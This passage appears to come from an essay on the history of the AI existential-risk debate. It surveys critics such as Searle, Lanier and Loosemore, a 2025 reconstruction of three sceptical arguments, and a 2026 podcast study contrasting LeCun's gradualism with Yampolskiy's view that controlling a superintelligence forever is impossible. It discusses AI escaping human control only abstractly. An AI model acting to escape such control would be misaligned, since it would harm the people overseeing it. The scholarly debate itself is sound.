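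The case itself was not made much more formally. Chalmers and Bostrom published in academic journals, but much of the case appeared in blog posts and in the Singularity Institute's self-published papers. This helps to explain why Goertzel had to assemble the argument before he could criticise it, and why critics so often answered Kurzweil or a Hollywood film instead. MIRI complained that Brooks and Searle had done this. Loosemore was an exception, and attacked the reasoning in detail.

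The experts' silence is weak evidence against the case. Many probably thought the idea silly, as the 2009 panel's scepticism suggests, but researchers who ignored the argument had not found a mistake in it and had little professional reason to look for one. Their silence also left both sides with fewer good critics than they needed.

### The same objections in 2025

Careful criticism is still scarce. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found plenty of scepticism in newspapers and on social media but hardly any in scholarly journals, with Müller and Cannon among the few exceptions. They therefore reconstructed three popular arguments, as Goertzel had done for the case that AI is dangerous. The first is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. The second, which they call the argument from human frailty,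 is that people are more to blame than machines, as Goertzel and Lanier tended to think. The third is that people will have many checkpoints at which to intervene. This is close to the argument from multiplied steps, since a catastrophe would require every checkpoint to fail.

The distraction argument has changed the most. Lanier worried about translators and drones, while recent critics point to misinformation, biased software and lost privacy. They also accuse AI companies of encouraging talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from regulation. In 2014 Horvitz asked whether fear might slow or stop valuable AI research, but *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that the same fear encouraged investment and a race between nations.

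Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Company executives signed a well-known 2023 statement about extinction, but so did many academics and others with nothing to sell. The critics would have a stronger case if they could show that a particular law or research programme on present harms had lost support because of talk about extinction.

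Searle's objection is much less prominent now. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on a popular technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about what would cause what and what would happen next, and seldom about current facts or whether extinction would be bad. Definitions and values mattered much more when guests discussed whether a machine can be a real companion, a question closer to Searle's.

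The contrast between two podcast guests is typical of the dispute, although podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, expects AI to improve gradually and thinks people will find a countermeasure for each new danger, much as they developed filters for spam. Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2015 survey of remedies with Sotala, thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as perpetual motion, and that nobody will get a second chance. Koçak and colleagues trace the two men's disagreement largely to different views on how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from its failures.
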